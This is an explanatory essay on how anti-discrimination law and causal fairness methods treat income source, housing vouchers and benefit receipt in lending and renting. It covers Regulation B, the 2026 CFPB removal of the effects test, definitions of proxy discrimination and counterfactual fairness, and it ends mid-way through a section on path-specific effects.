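# Fairness toward income, residence and benefit receipt when they are also legitimate grounds for a decision

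## How a person's income, address or benefits can be both protected and relevant

Anti-discrimination law usually works from a list of protected attributes, such as race, sex and religion, and forbids lenders, landlords, employers or public bodies to treat people worse because of them. Some lists also include socioeconomic attributes, such as the source of a person's income, where they live or the benefits they receive. These are harder to handle because they can be relevant to the decision. Race is hardly ever a good reason to refuse someone a loan, but low income often is, and a welfare office could not run a means-tested benefit without looking at income. The law therefore cannot ban all use of these attributes, and the argument is about which uses are fair.

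A hypothetical applicant in Maryland cannot work and lives on $900 a month of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for people who are disabled or old and have very little money. She asks a bank for a loan. The U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, the central section of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows the bank to ask how large her income is and whether it will last, but forbids it to discriminate against her because that income comes from public assistance. Some mortgage lenders have also asked applicants for details of their disabilities, or for a doctor's statement on how long the disability would last, according to *Social Security Disability Income Verification* (2014), a bulletin from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules for consumer lending. The CFPB warned that requiring extra paperwork only from benefit recipients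 may be illegal discrimination.

Next she tries to rent a flat for $2,000 a month. She has a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays $1,800 of the rent and leaves her to pay $200. The landlord has a common rule that tenants must earn three times the rent. She fails if the rule is applied to the whole rent, since she would need to earn $6,000 a month, but passes if it is applied to her share, since she would need only $600. The Equal Rights Center's *Housing Discrimination Against People With Vouchers Is Illegal In Maryland!*, a leaflet for tenants that uses the same rents, describes the $6,000 requirement as likely illegal and the $600 requirement as legal.

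In most US states, a person who receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI) qualifies on that ground for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The welfare office should therefore use her benefit status when it decides whether she is eligible, and she would complain if it ignored that status.

### Four roles for the same fact

Each office used the fact for a different purpose. In the Medicaid case it is an **eligibility criterion**, meaning that the scheme's rules make receipt of the benefit a condition of getting something else. The office draws no inference from it. Anyone who thinks the criterion is a bad one is objecting to the scheme, not to the clerk who applies it.

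When a landlord compares an applicant's $900 income with her $200 share of the rent, her income is **direct evidence** of her ability to pay, because both figures come from her own budget. Income is also direct evidence of need when a charity or council looks at what a household has left after rent.

Now suppose the bank's records show that past borrowers on benefits missed more payments than borrowers on wages. If the bank rates her lower because she receives a benefit, even though $900 would cover the instalments, it is using her benefit as a **risk predictor** and judging her by how other people repaid.

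Finally, a landlord who does not want Black tenants, or tenants with children, may turn away voucher holders because doing so keeps many of them out. The voucher is then a **proxy**, a variable that stands in for another one. The Equal Rights Center warns tenants about this practice.

The distinction between direct evidence and risk prediction is less sharp than it appears in these examples. A lender has to predict whether a benefit will continue, just as it has to predict whether a salaried applicant will keep her job. Any lender that looks beyond today's bank balance relies on what usually happens to other people. The difference of degree still matters in practice, because an applicant can correct an error in her own award letter but can do nothing about strangers' repayment records.

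### Where the law protects economic position, and in what words

Legal protection is patchy and depends on a statute's wording. The US credit statute of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and income that "derives from any public assistance program". That last clause protects the source of income but not its size. A bank may refuse our applicant because $900 is too little, provided it would also refuse someone with $900 in wages.

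The federal Fair Housing Act has no such clause. It covers race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, disability and the presence of children. Some states, counties and cities have passed source-of-income laws, which forbid landlords to reject tenants over where their rent money comes from. In September 2022 Brian Knudsen of the Poverty & Race Research Action Council (PRRAC), a civil rights policy group, counted 17 states, 21 counties and 85 cities with laws protecting voucher holders, and estimated that over 57 percent of voucher households lived under one. A similar estimate for 2018 was 34 percent, the National Low Income Housing Coalition noted in *Memo to Members* (2022). These laws generally also cover tenants who pay rent out of Social Security or SSI, and PRRAC adds alimony and child support. The laws have faced court challenges, including one from an Ithaca landlord who argued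 that the inspections attached to vouchers amounted to warrantless searches. Lower courts struck down New York's law, but the state's highest court upheld it on 23 November 2026, as Brand reported in *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters* (2026).

"Source of income" has the same limit as the credit clause. It doesn't help a cleaner who earns $1,500 a month and wants the $2,000 flat, because the problem is the amount of her income rather than its source.

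French law comes closer to protecting poverty itself. It added place of residence to its list of protected grounds in 2014, and a law of June 2016 added "particular vulnerability" resulting from a person's economic situation, where that situation is apparent or known to whoever discriminates. The 2016 clause appears in *Accès aux droits et discriminations* (2026), a survey report by the Défenseur des droits, the French public ombudsman for rights and discrimination. Economic position still plays a part in ordinary decisions. In the ombudsman's survey, 29 percent of the people most exposed to poverty reported discrimination when looking for housing, against 8 percent of everyone else. Of those in the first group who reported it, 30 percent attributed it to their economic or social situation. The ombudsman suggests that landlords' income requirements may explain part of the gap. A tenant can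 therefore see discrimination in an income requirement that the landlord considers prudent, and the survey results can't settle which of them is right.

Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms prohibits discrimination based on "social condition", which tribunals there have applied to landlords who turned away welfare recipients. South Africa's equality statute of 2000 leaves socio-economic status out of its main list of prohibited grounds and names it in a separate section as a ground that deserves special consideration for inclusion. The statute still lets courts recognise unlisted grounds when treatment based on them entrenches systemic disadvantage or undermines human dignity, so a claimant can argue that socio-economic status qualifies.

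EU law states a broad principle against discrimination, but its rules for private firms cover fewer grounds. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on any ground, including "social origin", "property" and "birth", but it addresses EU institutions and member states and does not directly bind a private bank or landlord. The directives that reach private firms cover race and ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. None of the four listed in the paper covers income or benefits. Credit may be an exception. The paper quotes a 2021 draft of a new consumer credit directive that would forbid lenders to discriminate on any ground in Article 21, or by nationality or place of residence. Read literally, this would forbid lenders to hold "property" against a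 borrower, though it is hard to believe that anyone intended that.

The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 has nine protected characteristics, including age and sexual orientation, but none is economic. Section 1 of the Act contains a duty on certain public bodies to consider, when they make strategic decisions, how to reduce inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage. Ministers brought this duty into force for Scotland in 2018 and for Wales in 2021. A person turned away by a landlord or council cannot sue for damages under it, and it doesn't apply to private firms.

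In many places, the law does not prohibit discrimination against people for being poor. Refusing every applicant below a certain income is not, by itself, discrimination on a protected ground. The refused applicants can claim discrimination only if they are disproportionately Black, female or disabled, and the claim is then about race, sex or disability.

Financial hardship often overlaps heavily with protected characteristics such as disability and origin. The French ombudsman interviewed 5,030 people by telephone between October 2024 and January 2025 and identified the tenth most exposed to financial hardship. In that group, 36 percent had an officially recognised disability, against 13 percent of the rest, and 39 percent said they were perceived as Black, Arab or North African, against 10 percent. Some of this overlap comes from how the ombudsman picked the group, using a statistical model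 that predicted financial hardship from disability and perceived origin, among other things. But the model gives weight to those variables only to the extent that they predict the hardship people reported, so the method does not account for the whole link.

### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and justification

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A standard example is a bank that demands a doctor's letter from benefit recipients but nothing comparable from wage earners. Showing that the demand was useful does little to help the bank, because a general business reason is usually no defence to direct discrimination.

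Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, concerns a rule that looks neutral. Imagine a lender that accepts only an employer's pay slips as proof of income. The rule mentions no benefit and no disability, but our applicant has no employer and can never satisfy it. In American law the idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employment case that the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The CFPB's 2014 bulletin contains the version that then applied to credit, and it breaks down into steps:

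1. The challenger points to a particular practice and shows that it falls more heavily on a protected group. Here that is easy: no one who lives wholly on benefits has pay slips.
2. The lender answers with a legitimate business need. It has to verify income somehow.
3. The case then turns on whether the lender could meet that need about as well by less harmful means. It could accept the letter in which the government confirms the benefit.

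The lender in this example probably loses at the last step. If the rule instead required income of at least three times the monthly repayment, the lender would probably win, because it is hard to name another test that predicts repayment as well and excludes fewer poor people. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 sets a similar test, which lawyers call proportionality. The rule must have a legitimate aim, and the means must be appropriate and necessary.

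The second step, showing business necessity, is especially important for socioeconomic attributes. A rule that closely tracks benefit income may simply be measuring ability to pay, whereas one that closely tracks race looks suspicious and needs explaining. According to the summary of the legal literature in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), American courts have also made this step easier to satisfy over time, to the point where business necessity covers almost anything that furthers a firm's goals.

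The test may also not cover benefit income at all. In the *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), consumer advocates argued that Congress wrote the *Griggs* idea into the credit statute by banning discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and so on, but conceded that the clause on public assistance uses "because" instead. If this argument is right, benefit recipients seem to have a weaker claim than the other groups. The CFPB has since rejected the argument for every group. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* records an April 2026 amendment to Regulation B under which the credit statute recognises no disparate-impact liability.

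### Three meanings of proxy discrimination

People who disagree about much else tend to agree that proxy discrimination is bad. Tschantz, a computer scientist, reviewed how researchers use the term and found that they mean different things by it. In each case, a model predicts some outcome, such as default, and should not rely on a sensitive attribute, called the target. The model also has access to another variable, called the proxy. The definitions differ on what else must be true for this to count as proxy discrimination.

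One answer is that a variable is a proxy for a target when the two are **statistically dependent**, meaning that they go together in the data. People use the word this way when they call a postcode a proxy for race. But nearly everything of interest correlates at least weakly with race or wealth, and the correlation varies with the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no link with the target in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Under this definition, whether the variable is a proxy depends on which population is considered. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele also correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race.

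Defining a proxy as anything that correlates with a protected attribute works especially badly for economic attributes. Any decent measure of ability to pay will correlate with being poor, so every credit score would count as a proxy for poverty, and calling a particular score a proxy would not distinguish it from any other.

A second family of definitions is based on **causation**. At minimum, these definitions require that changing the proxy while holding the model's other inputs fixed would change its output. Some researchers also require that the target causes the proxy, which takes a causal diagram to establish. Tschantz doubts that this added requirement matches how people use the word "proxy". In his counterexample, Walmart considered having its workers collect shopping carts, which would deter people likely to have high healthcare costs. Willingness to collect carts would have served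 as a proxy for low medical bills even though neither causes the other, because good health causes both.

The lawyers Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz give a more demanding causal definition, under which a variable is an objectionable proxy if it is useful to the decision-maker *because* of its link with the target. This suggests a check on the data. If the proxy adds no information about the outcome once we know the target, but the target still adds information once we know the proxy, then the proxy was useful because of its link with the target.

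Darcy Steeg Morris, Schwarcz and Joshua Teitelbaum tested whether credit-based insurance scores, which car insurers use to predict claims, merely stand in for income. Their method, as Tschantz describes it, is to fit the prediction model with and without income and compare the weight on the score. If the weight shrinks when income is added, the score had been standing in for income. If the weight barely changes, the score predicts claims for some other reason. The method can mislead, because when two variables predict equally well, one common technique (ridge regression) splits the weight evenly between them. Each can then look like a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor starts with.

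The third meaning is **intention**. The decision-maker selects one group in order to reach another, like the landlord who bans vouchers to keep out families. His ban may not have that effect if most voucher holders in his town are single pensioners, and a landlord who bans vouchers for another reason may still exclude many families. People generally agree that using a proxy to harm a protected group out of hostility is wrong, and it is often illegal. Cases are harder to judge when a firm intends no harm but wants accurate predictions, and a proxy happens to provide them.

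Tschantz favours no single account of proxy discrimination. He treats it as a cluster of related concerns, and thinks that strictly eliminating it would require either an artificially narrow definition or a ban on almost all classification. That seems right, but economic attributes raise a further complication that deserves more attention. The familiar worry is that an innocent variable stands in for a protected one, but the legal scholar Deborah Hellman has looked at the reverse, where the protected trait stands in for something innocent. A bank does this when it marks down benefit income as a sign of default risk. It is interested in benefit receipt only as an easy way to guess who will repay.

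### Why deleting the attribute does not settle the matter

The obvious remedy is to remove the attribute from the data, which computer scientists call blindness, or fairness through unawareness. Most researchers in the field consider it a poor solution, though it stops the crudest direct discrimination and is easy to check. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose argument Tschantz reports, add that openly using a sensitive trait reinforces contempt for the people who have it in a way that covert use does not.

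A model can reconstruct a deleted field from the fields that remain. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them live on benefits. The lender deletes the field for source of income but keeps the field for employer, which is blank for 190 of the 200 benefit recipients and for 80 of the other 800 applicants, mostly pensioners and the self-employed. If recipients defaulted more often in the past, a model trained on those records will learn to give lower scores to applicants with a blank employer field. That penalty affects 95 percent of the recipients and 10 percent of the other applicants. With more variables, such as the applicant's postcode or the day of the month on which money arrives, the model can identify recipients more accurately by combining fields that each look harmless.

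The other reason, which matters more for income and benefits than for race, is that deletion removes facts the applicant needs the decision-maker to see. Our applicant passes the landlord's test only because he looks at her voucher and applies the rule to her $200. A landlord who cannot see the source of the rent will compare $900 with $6,000 and reject her, along with every other voucher holder. The bank has a similar problem, because the benefit letter that proves her income will continue can hardly do so without revealing that the income is a benefit. The welfare office would have no information left on which to base a decision.

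Deleting such data also makes discrimination harder to detect. Regoli and colleagues describe a team that builds a system to rank job applicants and removes any unjustified influence of gender and nationality. When the boss asks about political and religious opinion, the team has no answer because it never collected that information. Similarly, a lender that does not record who lives on benefits cannot find out whether it turns them down more often than wage earners with the same income.

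## Benefit income in United States credit law

Congress added benefit income to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on 23 March 1976, according to *Title 15, United States Code Section 1691* (2013), a compiled legislative history, and the same amendment let lenders ask about that income for limited purposes. The statute's text on govinfo, the federal government's document site, allows a lender to ask whether income comes from public assistance in order to judge its "amount and probable continuance", the applicant's credit history or another relevant element of creditworthiness.

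Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve Board, which set them out in Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (the Bureau) took over the regulation in 2011.

### The ban and its exceptions

The main provisions are § 1002.6(b)(2) and § 1002.6(b)(5) of Regulation B. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* contains both, along with the official commentary, which explains how the Bureau interprets them.

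Paragraph (b)(2) bars a lender from taking into account an applicant's age, or whether her income comes from a public assistance program, unless an exception applies. The exceptions depend on how the lender makes its decisions.

Some lenders use a **credit scoring system**, which the Federal Reserve's parallel regulation (govinfo, 2022) describes as evaluating creditworthiness "mechanically". An applicant gets points for facts such as her years in a job, and the lender sets the points based on how earlier borrowers repaid. Regulation B calls any other method, typically a loan officer reading a file, a **judgmental system**.

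Regulation B lets a statistically sound credit scoring system use age as a predictor. A lender can give 25-year-olds fewer points than 45-year-olds if 25-year-olds have defaulted more often, but it must give applicants of 62 and over at least as many points as the best-scoring younger group. The regulation does not let lenders deduct points for benefit receipt, however strongly their records link it with default.

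In a judgmental system the lender may consider benefit receipt, but only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness". The commentary gives three examples of what it may look into:

1. How long is the applicant likely to remain eligible for the benefit?
2. Does her eligibility depend on her dependents, as with social security payments to a minor?
3. If she defaulted, could the lender garnish the benefit, meaning collect the debt directly from the payments?

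Eligibility and dependents both affect whether the income will continue. Whether the income can be garnished affects what the lender can recover if the borrower stops paying. Federal law generally bars private creditors from garnishing Social Security and SSI, so almost everyone who lives on these benefits has income that a lender can't garnish. A lender that gives this factor much weight marks down every SSI recipient because of how the program works, without learning anything about the individual applicant.

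That is hard to reconcile with paragraph (b)(5), which covers income more generally. A lender may consider the amount and probable continuance of any income, but it may not discount income because it is a benefit. The commentary adds that the lender must judge whether benefit income is reliable from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from statistics about a group. The same duty applies to part-time wages, alimony, child support and retirement benefits. A bank therefore may not reduce all benefit income by 20 percent on the grounds that benefits tend to stop sooner than wages.

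Under the commentary, lenders can add up all the income an applicant states without checking any of it, or check each part and count only what proves reliable. If they check only some parts, they must treat any protected income they didn't check as reliable. For example, a loan officer who phones an applicant's employer to check her wages but doesn't check her benefit must count the benefit in full.

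### Two borrowers with the same income

Suppose two people each have an income of $1,800 a month. One works full time in a warehouse. The other lives on a benefit that ends in about six years, when her child turns 18. Each wants a loan with instalments of $250 a month.

If the loan runs for three years, her benefit, which has 72 months left, will outlast the 36 instalments. The two applicants are then equal on both the amount of their income and its continuance. If the lender approves him and refuses her, or charges her more, almost the only remaining explanation is the source of her income, and the Act forbids treating her differently for that reason. The lender could still point to garnishment, which leaves it considerable room to justify the difference.

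If the loan runs for ten years, 48 of the 120 instalments, totalling $12,000, fall due after her benefit ends. The lender can work this out from the terms of her benefit and the child's date of birth. It may take the shortfall into account, and may refuse her if she has no other income in prospect. But it should also ask how she expects to live afterwards, because its duty is to look at her circumstances and she may plan to go back to work. It could also consider a shorter loan. The commentary makes a similar suggestion for elderly applicants, who might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5 percent down but might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter term.

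The warehouse worker's wages are not guaranteed for ten years either. CFPB's *Can a lender or broker consider whether I receive income*, a page of advice for borrowers, explains that a lender may consider whether a benefit will continue "like any other income", so the lender could also ask whether his job will continue. In practice, the lender will probably assume that he will keep the job or find another. This assumption helps him, and it is a group statistic because it is based on what usually happens to workers. The lender may rely on it because the duty of individual assessment does not cover full-time wages.

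The different treatment still seems fair for the ten-year loan, because her benefit is almost certain to end and his wages are not. But her income may well be safer than his for the three-year loan.

### What individual assessment can mean for a learned score

The commentary on § 1002.6 has no passage on machine learning. Many lenders now use models that learn from past loans how much weight to give each fact about an applicant, so every weight is a statistic about other borrowers. If the duty of individual assessment ruled out all use of other people's records, no learned score could use benefit income. The commentary expressly allows scoring systems to count that income, so the duty must be narrower.

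Suppose a lender has lent to 9,000 wage earners, of whom 450 (5 percent) defaulted, and to 1,000 benefit recipients, of whom 80 (8 percent) defaulted. A model trained on these records with source of income as an input will learn to score recipients lower. But 300 of the recipients lost their benefit before the loan was paid off, and 50 of them defaulted, about 17 percent. Of the 700 who kept their benefit throughout, only 30 defaulted, about 4 percent. An applicant whose benefit will outlast her loan belongs with the 700, who defaulted slightly less often than the wage earners, but the model scores her lower because of the defaults among the 300.

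The lender can avoid this by first using the applicant's own documents to work out how much reliable income she has, then giving the model that result without the source. For the three-year loan, the mother's figure is $1,800 a month for the whole term, the same as the warehouse worker's. For the ten-year loan, it is $1,800 a month for 72 months and nothing after that, an average of $1,080 a month over the term. The commentary describes a similar method of checking each part of an applicant's income and counting what is reliable. The lender should ask all applicants when their income is due to end, including workers on fixed-term contracts, because otherwise a filled-in end date would reveal who lives on benefits.

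This is still a group statistic. The model learned from other borrowers how much an early end to income matters, and the 4 percent figure also describes a group, only a smaller one. No lender can avoid this, because any forecast about one person assumes that she resembles some other people. Individual assessment can still determine which facts put her in a group. They should be facts about her own payments, which she can document and dispute, rather than the mere fact that she receives a benefit. This is less than the term "individual assessment" implies, but in the example it decides whether she gets the three-year loan on the same terms as the worker.

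A weakness of the two-step method that is harder to fix is that the model may still identify recipients from other facts, such as the blank employer field described earlier, and lower their scores. The mother's score would then be lower because she resembles other recipients, even though the lender assessed her income individually and nobody used the forbidden fact directly. The obvious basis for challenging such a model would be the rule against unequal effects, which the Bureau has now removed from Regulation B.

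### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve Board put that rule, known as the **effects test**, into Regulation B in 1977. The Board relied on congressional committee reports, including a Senate report which said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Bureau proposed its amendment that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, adopted the proposed text unchanged. The amendment took effect on 21 July.

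Now that the effects test is gone, a neutral criterion breaks the rule only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on that characteristic. The amendment also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit to spoken and written words and images, so it no longer covers business practices in general.

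Benefit recipients lose less from this than other groups do, because the Bureau left paragraphs (b)(2) and (b)(5) in place. The commentary still forbids lenders to exclude protected income automatically, and the lender in the previous section that accepts only an employer's pay slips as proof of income arguably does so. A recipient may therefore have a claim without relying on an effects test. A Black applicant disadvantaged by a neutral rule has no comparable provision to use.

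Recipients do lose protection against neutral rules that don't affect how their income is counted. A lender might require two years with the same employer, or use a model that penalises a blank employer field. The lender would have had to justify the effect on benefit recipients under the old text, but under the new one it has to do so only if someone meant to disadvantage them.

With a learned model, that means looking at the people who built and used it. A team that included the employer field because it made predictions more accurate did not intend to harm recipients. If the lender then tests the model, finds that the field lowers the scores of nearly all recipients, and keeps the field, it is unclear whether knowing about the harm counts as intending it. In constitutional cases the Supreme Court has distinguished between acting because of a harm and acting in spite of it, and under that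 approach the lender would probably win. Industry commenters asked the Bureau to say that statistical imbalances alone do not prove intentional discrimination, and the Bureau left the matter to the courts.

This gives lenders a reason not to test their decisions for bias, since a lender that runs no tests has no awkward results to explain. Some lenders had asked the Bureau to confirm that they may keep estimating their applicants' demographics to check their own decisions, but it declined to add anything to the rule. Once the rule applies, banks no longer have a legal duty to test their AI algorithms for accidental bias, according to American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

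### The Bureau's reasons and the critics' replies

The Bureau's main argument is about wording. The Supreme Court has allowed effects claims under statutes that mention the consequences of an action. The employment statute in *Griggs* covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers refusals that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. The credit statute forbids lenders to discriminate but has no such phrase.

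Critics pointed to the Fair Housing Act's separate section on home lending, which also lacks such a phrase but which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows effects claims. The Bureau replied that this section comes with an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit statute has nothing similar. That difference is real, but the two laws use similar language about a similar business, and this looks like the weakest point in the Bureau's case.

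One of the critics' arguments relied on the statute's exception for questions about benefits, which allows them only for certain purposes. A policy group argued that Congress would have no reason to restrict questions a lender asks for a neutral purpose unless neutral practices could also be unlawful. The Bureau replied, more convincingly, that a question about benefits is evidence that the lender may be considering a forbidden ground, and so is not neutral. On that view, Congress needed the exception even if it was concerned only with direct discrimination.

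Critics also noted that courts setting punitive damages under the statute must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. In the Bureau's view, this requirement could equally refer to degrees of intention, with recklessness at the lower end.

The critics' case is stronger on the history. The Senate report dates from the year Congress rewrote the statute, federal agencies had read the law the same way ever since, and Congress turned down bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. The Bureau gave this history little weight. It reasoned that Congress voted on the statute, not the report, and that a later Congress that leaves a law alone has not necessarily approved of how courts read it. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the statute allows effects claims, but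 without analysing its text, and two others have assumed that it does without deciding.

The Bureau also rejected the consumer advocates' contrast between "on the basis of" and the supposedly narrower "because" in the benefits clause. It thought that Congress had probably chosen the words for grammatical reasons, and observed that *Griggs* interpreted a ban on discrimination "because of" race. If a court restores the effects test, it could use the Bureau's reasoning to conclude that the test also protects benefit recipients.

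On policy, the Bureau worried that lenders who fear effects claims would weigh race and sex to even out their results, which may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also thought the effects test could hold back AI models that might widen access to credit. Opponents answered that the proposal gave no example of lenders doing this, and that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

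The constitutional concern has little to do with benefit income. American courts do not treat the receipt of welfare as a suspect classification like race, and the Bureau raised the concern only about "certain" protected classes. A lender that changes its model so that benefit recipients no longer lose points for a blank employer field does not classify anyone by race. The Bureau could have kept the effects test for benefit income if the constitutional argument were its only one, but its reading of the text rules out the test for every ground in the statute.

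### Loans reserved for benefit recipients

A **special purpose credit program** offers loans to people who don't meet a lender's ordinary standards. It can make benefit receipt an eligibility criterion, so this protected characteristic can help an applicant qualify. The old rules allowed a for-profit lender to run such a program for people who otherwise would probably not get the credit or would get it on worse terms.

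CFPB's *§ 1002.8 Special purpose credit programs* sets out the new conditions. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as eligibility criteria. They may still use benefit receipt, but they must explain in a written plan why the program needs that criterion and why a program without it would not work. The program must serve people who would otherwise not get the credit at all; being offered worse terms no longer qualifies them. The lender must also have evidence, for each borrower, that without the program she would not receive the credit "as a result of those specific characteristics".

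A bank that wants to help people on disability benefits will have trouble meeting that last condition. It has to show that, outside the program, each borrower would go without the loan because they receive benefits. But refusing people for that reason is illegal, so the evidence could be used to show that the bank discriminates illegally. The bank might argue that it would have refused the borrower for a lawful reason connected with the benefit, such as an early end date. The text does not make clear whether that would be enough, and a cautious bank may decide not to offer the program.

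The extra conditions do not apply to programs that federal or state law authorises for economically disadvantaged people, or that non-profit organisations run for them. A bank can also choose borrowers because they have low incomes, since low income is not a protected ground in the credit statute. After the amendment, the Bureau withdrew its 2020 guidance on setting up special purpose programs, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

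### Court challenges and state law

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the amendment. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, the firms BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders check for discrimination and expect to lose business under the amendment. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the amendment contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and the courts. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also argue that the Bureau broke the federal statute on how agencies make rules, and that the appointment of its acting director separately makes the amendment invalid.

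They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case is pending, so lenders have had to follow the new version since July. The two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well side with the Bureau.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. It challenges the same three parts of the amendment: the effects test, discouragement and special purpose programs. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, describes the harm to women and communities of colour but does not mention benefit recipients.

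The amendment does not change other laws that cover unequal effects. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, but a benefit recipient would have to base her claim on a ground it lists, such as disability. State law may give her more protection. On 15 December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on unequal effects that covers home lending, housing and employment. According to the lawsuit described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), state officials have named minimum income requirements and credit history among the practices the rule can reach. New Jersey's anti-discrimination statute also protects the source of lawful income used for rent or mortgage payments, so in principle a benefit recipient could rely on the rule directly.

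The Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's national trade group, sued on 3 September to have the New Jersey rule struck down. It complains that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large. It also objects that the lender must prove there was no less discriminatory way to reach its goal, a burden the association says federal law puts on the challenger. It argues that the safest course for a lender would then be to consider race, which federal law forbids. That argument is much weaker for a claim about benefit income, since a lender can examine how a minimum income rule affects benefit recipients without considering anyone's race.

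## Causal models of which influences a lender may allow

Regulation B lets a lender consider how large an applicant's benefit income is and how long it will last, but not the bare fact that it is a benefit. Since about 2017, computer scientists have developed a general version of this idea. They draw a diagram of the routes by which a protected attribute could affect a decision, choose which routes are acceptable, and build a model that blocks the others. This suits credit, where people mostly argue about why scores differ between groups. But most of this work treats race or sex as the protected attribute and income as something it affects. The method has to be modified when the source of the income is itself the protected attribute.

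### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, with no loops. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, introduce the idea with a well-known dispute over admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Men were 14 percent more likely than women to get in. But women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and after adjusting for department, women did slightly better than men. In the diagram, the direct path is an arrow from gender to admission. The indirect path goes from gender to choice of department, the mediator, and then to admission. Most people would object to an effect along the direct path and accept one along the indirect path.

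Two variables can also be associated when neither causes the other. If a factory closes, some of its workers go on benefits and some miss loan payments because their savings are gone. The closure is then a confounder, and researchers call the association it creates spurious.

To calculate anything, the analyst needs an equation for each node, which computes its value from the nodes that point to it and from a background term for everything unmeasured. With these equations she can ask what would have happened to one particular applicant if that applicant had lived on wages. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe the steps:

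1. Estimate the applicant's background terms from what the file shows about her.
2. Replace the equation for her source of income with the value "wages".
3. Recompute everything downstream, keeping her background terms as they were.

### From blocking every path to blocking some

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction **counterfactually fair** if changing the protected attribute in this way would not change it. With A for the attribute, X for the other facts in the file and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction the person would have received if her attribute had been a′, the condition is

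P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and every a′. The easiest way to meet it is to use only variables that the attribute does not affect.

One of their examples shows how this differs from deleting the attribute. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while members of a certain race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race. A simple linear model that includes both race and car colour can separate the part of the preference that reflects aggression, which makes the prices fair.

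The condition is very strict. Suppose someone loses her job because of racial prejudice and defaults on a loan as a result. Even a perfect forecast of default would violate the condition, because her race is among the causes of the default. This is defensible for race, since the lender would otherwise pass on someone else's discrimination. Applying the condition to benefit receipt would be absurd, because living on a benefit affects a person's income, so the lender could not consider the size of that income at all.

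Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, loosened the rule in two ways. The first starts from what they call the skeptic's viewpoint, under which every path from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a **resolving variable**. This is a variable that the attribute influences in a way we accept, like choice of department at Berkeley. A prediction shows "unresolved discrimination" if some path reaches it without passing through one. The second starts from a benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path except those that run through a proxy, such as a name or a postcode. A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to a different value would leave the distribution of R unchanged:

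P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means that someone sets the value, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. Removing a proxy's effect on the decision can require the lender to keep the proxy in the model. Suppose living in a certain district lowers an applicant's credit-record score by 10 points because few banks operate there, and the lender's model gives half a point for each point of that score. Living there then lowers her result by 5 points, even if the model has no field for the district. The model can add those points back only if it includes the district.

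**Path-specific fairness** goes further and judges each path separately. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, build on standard measures of how much of an effect travels along each path. With a for the attribute's actual value, a′ for a baseline, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome, these are

- Natural direct effect: E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))]

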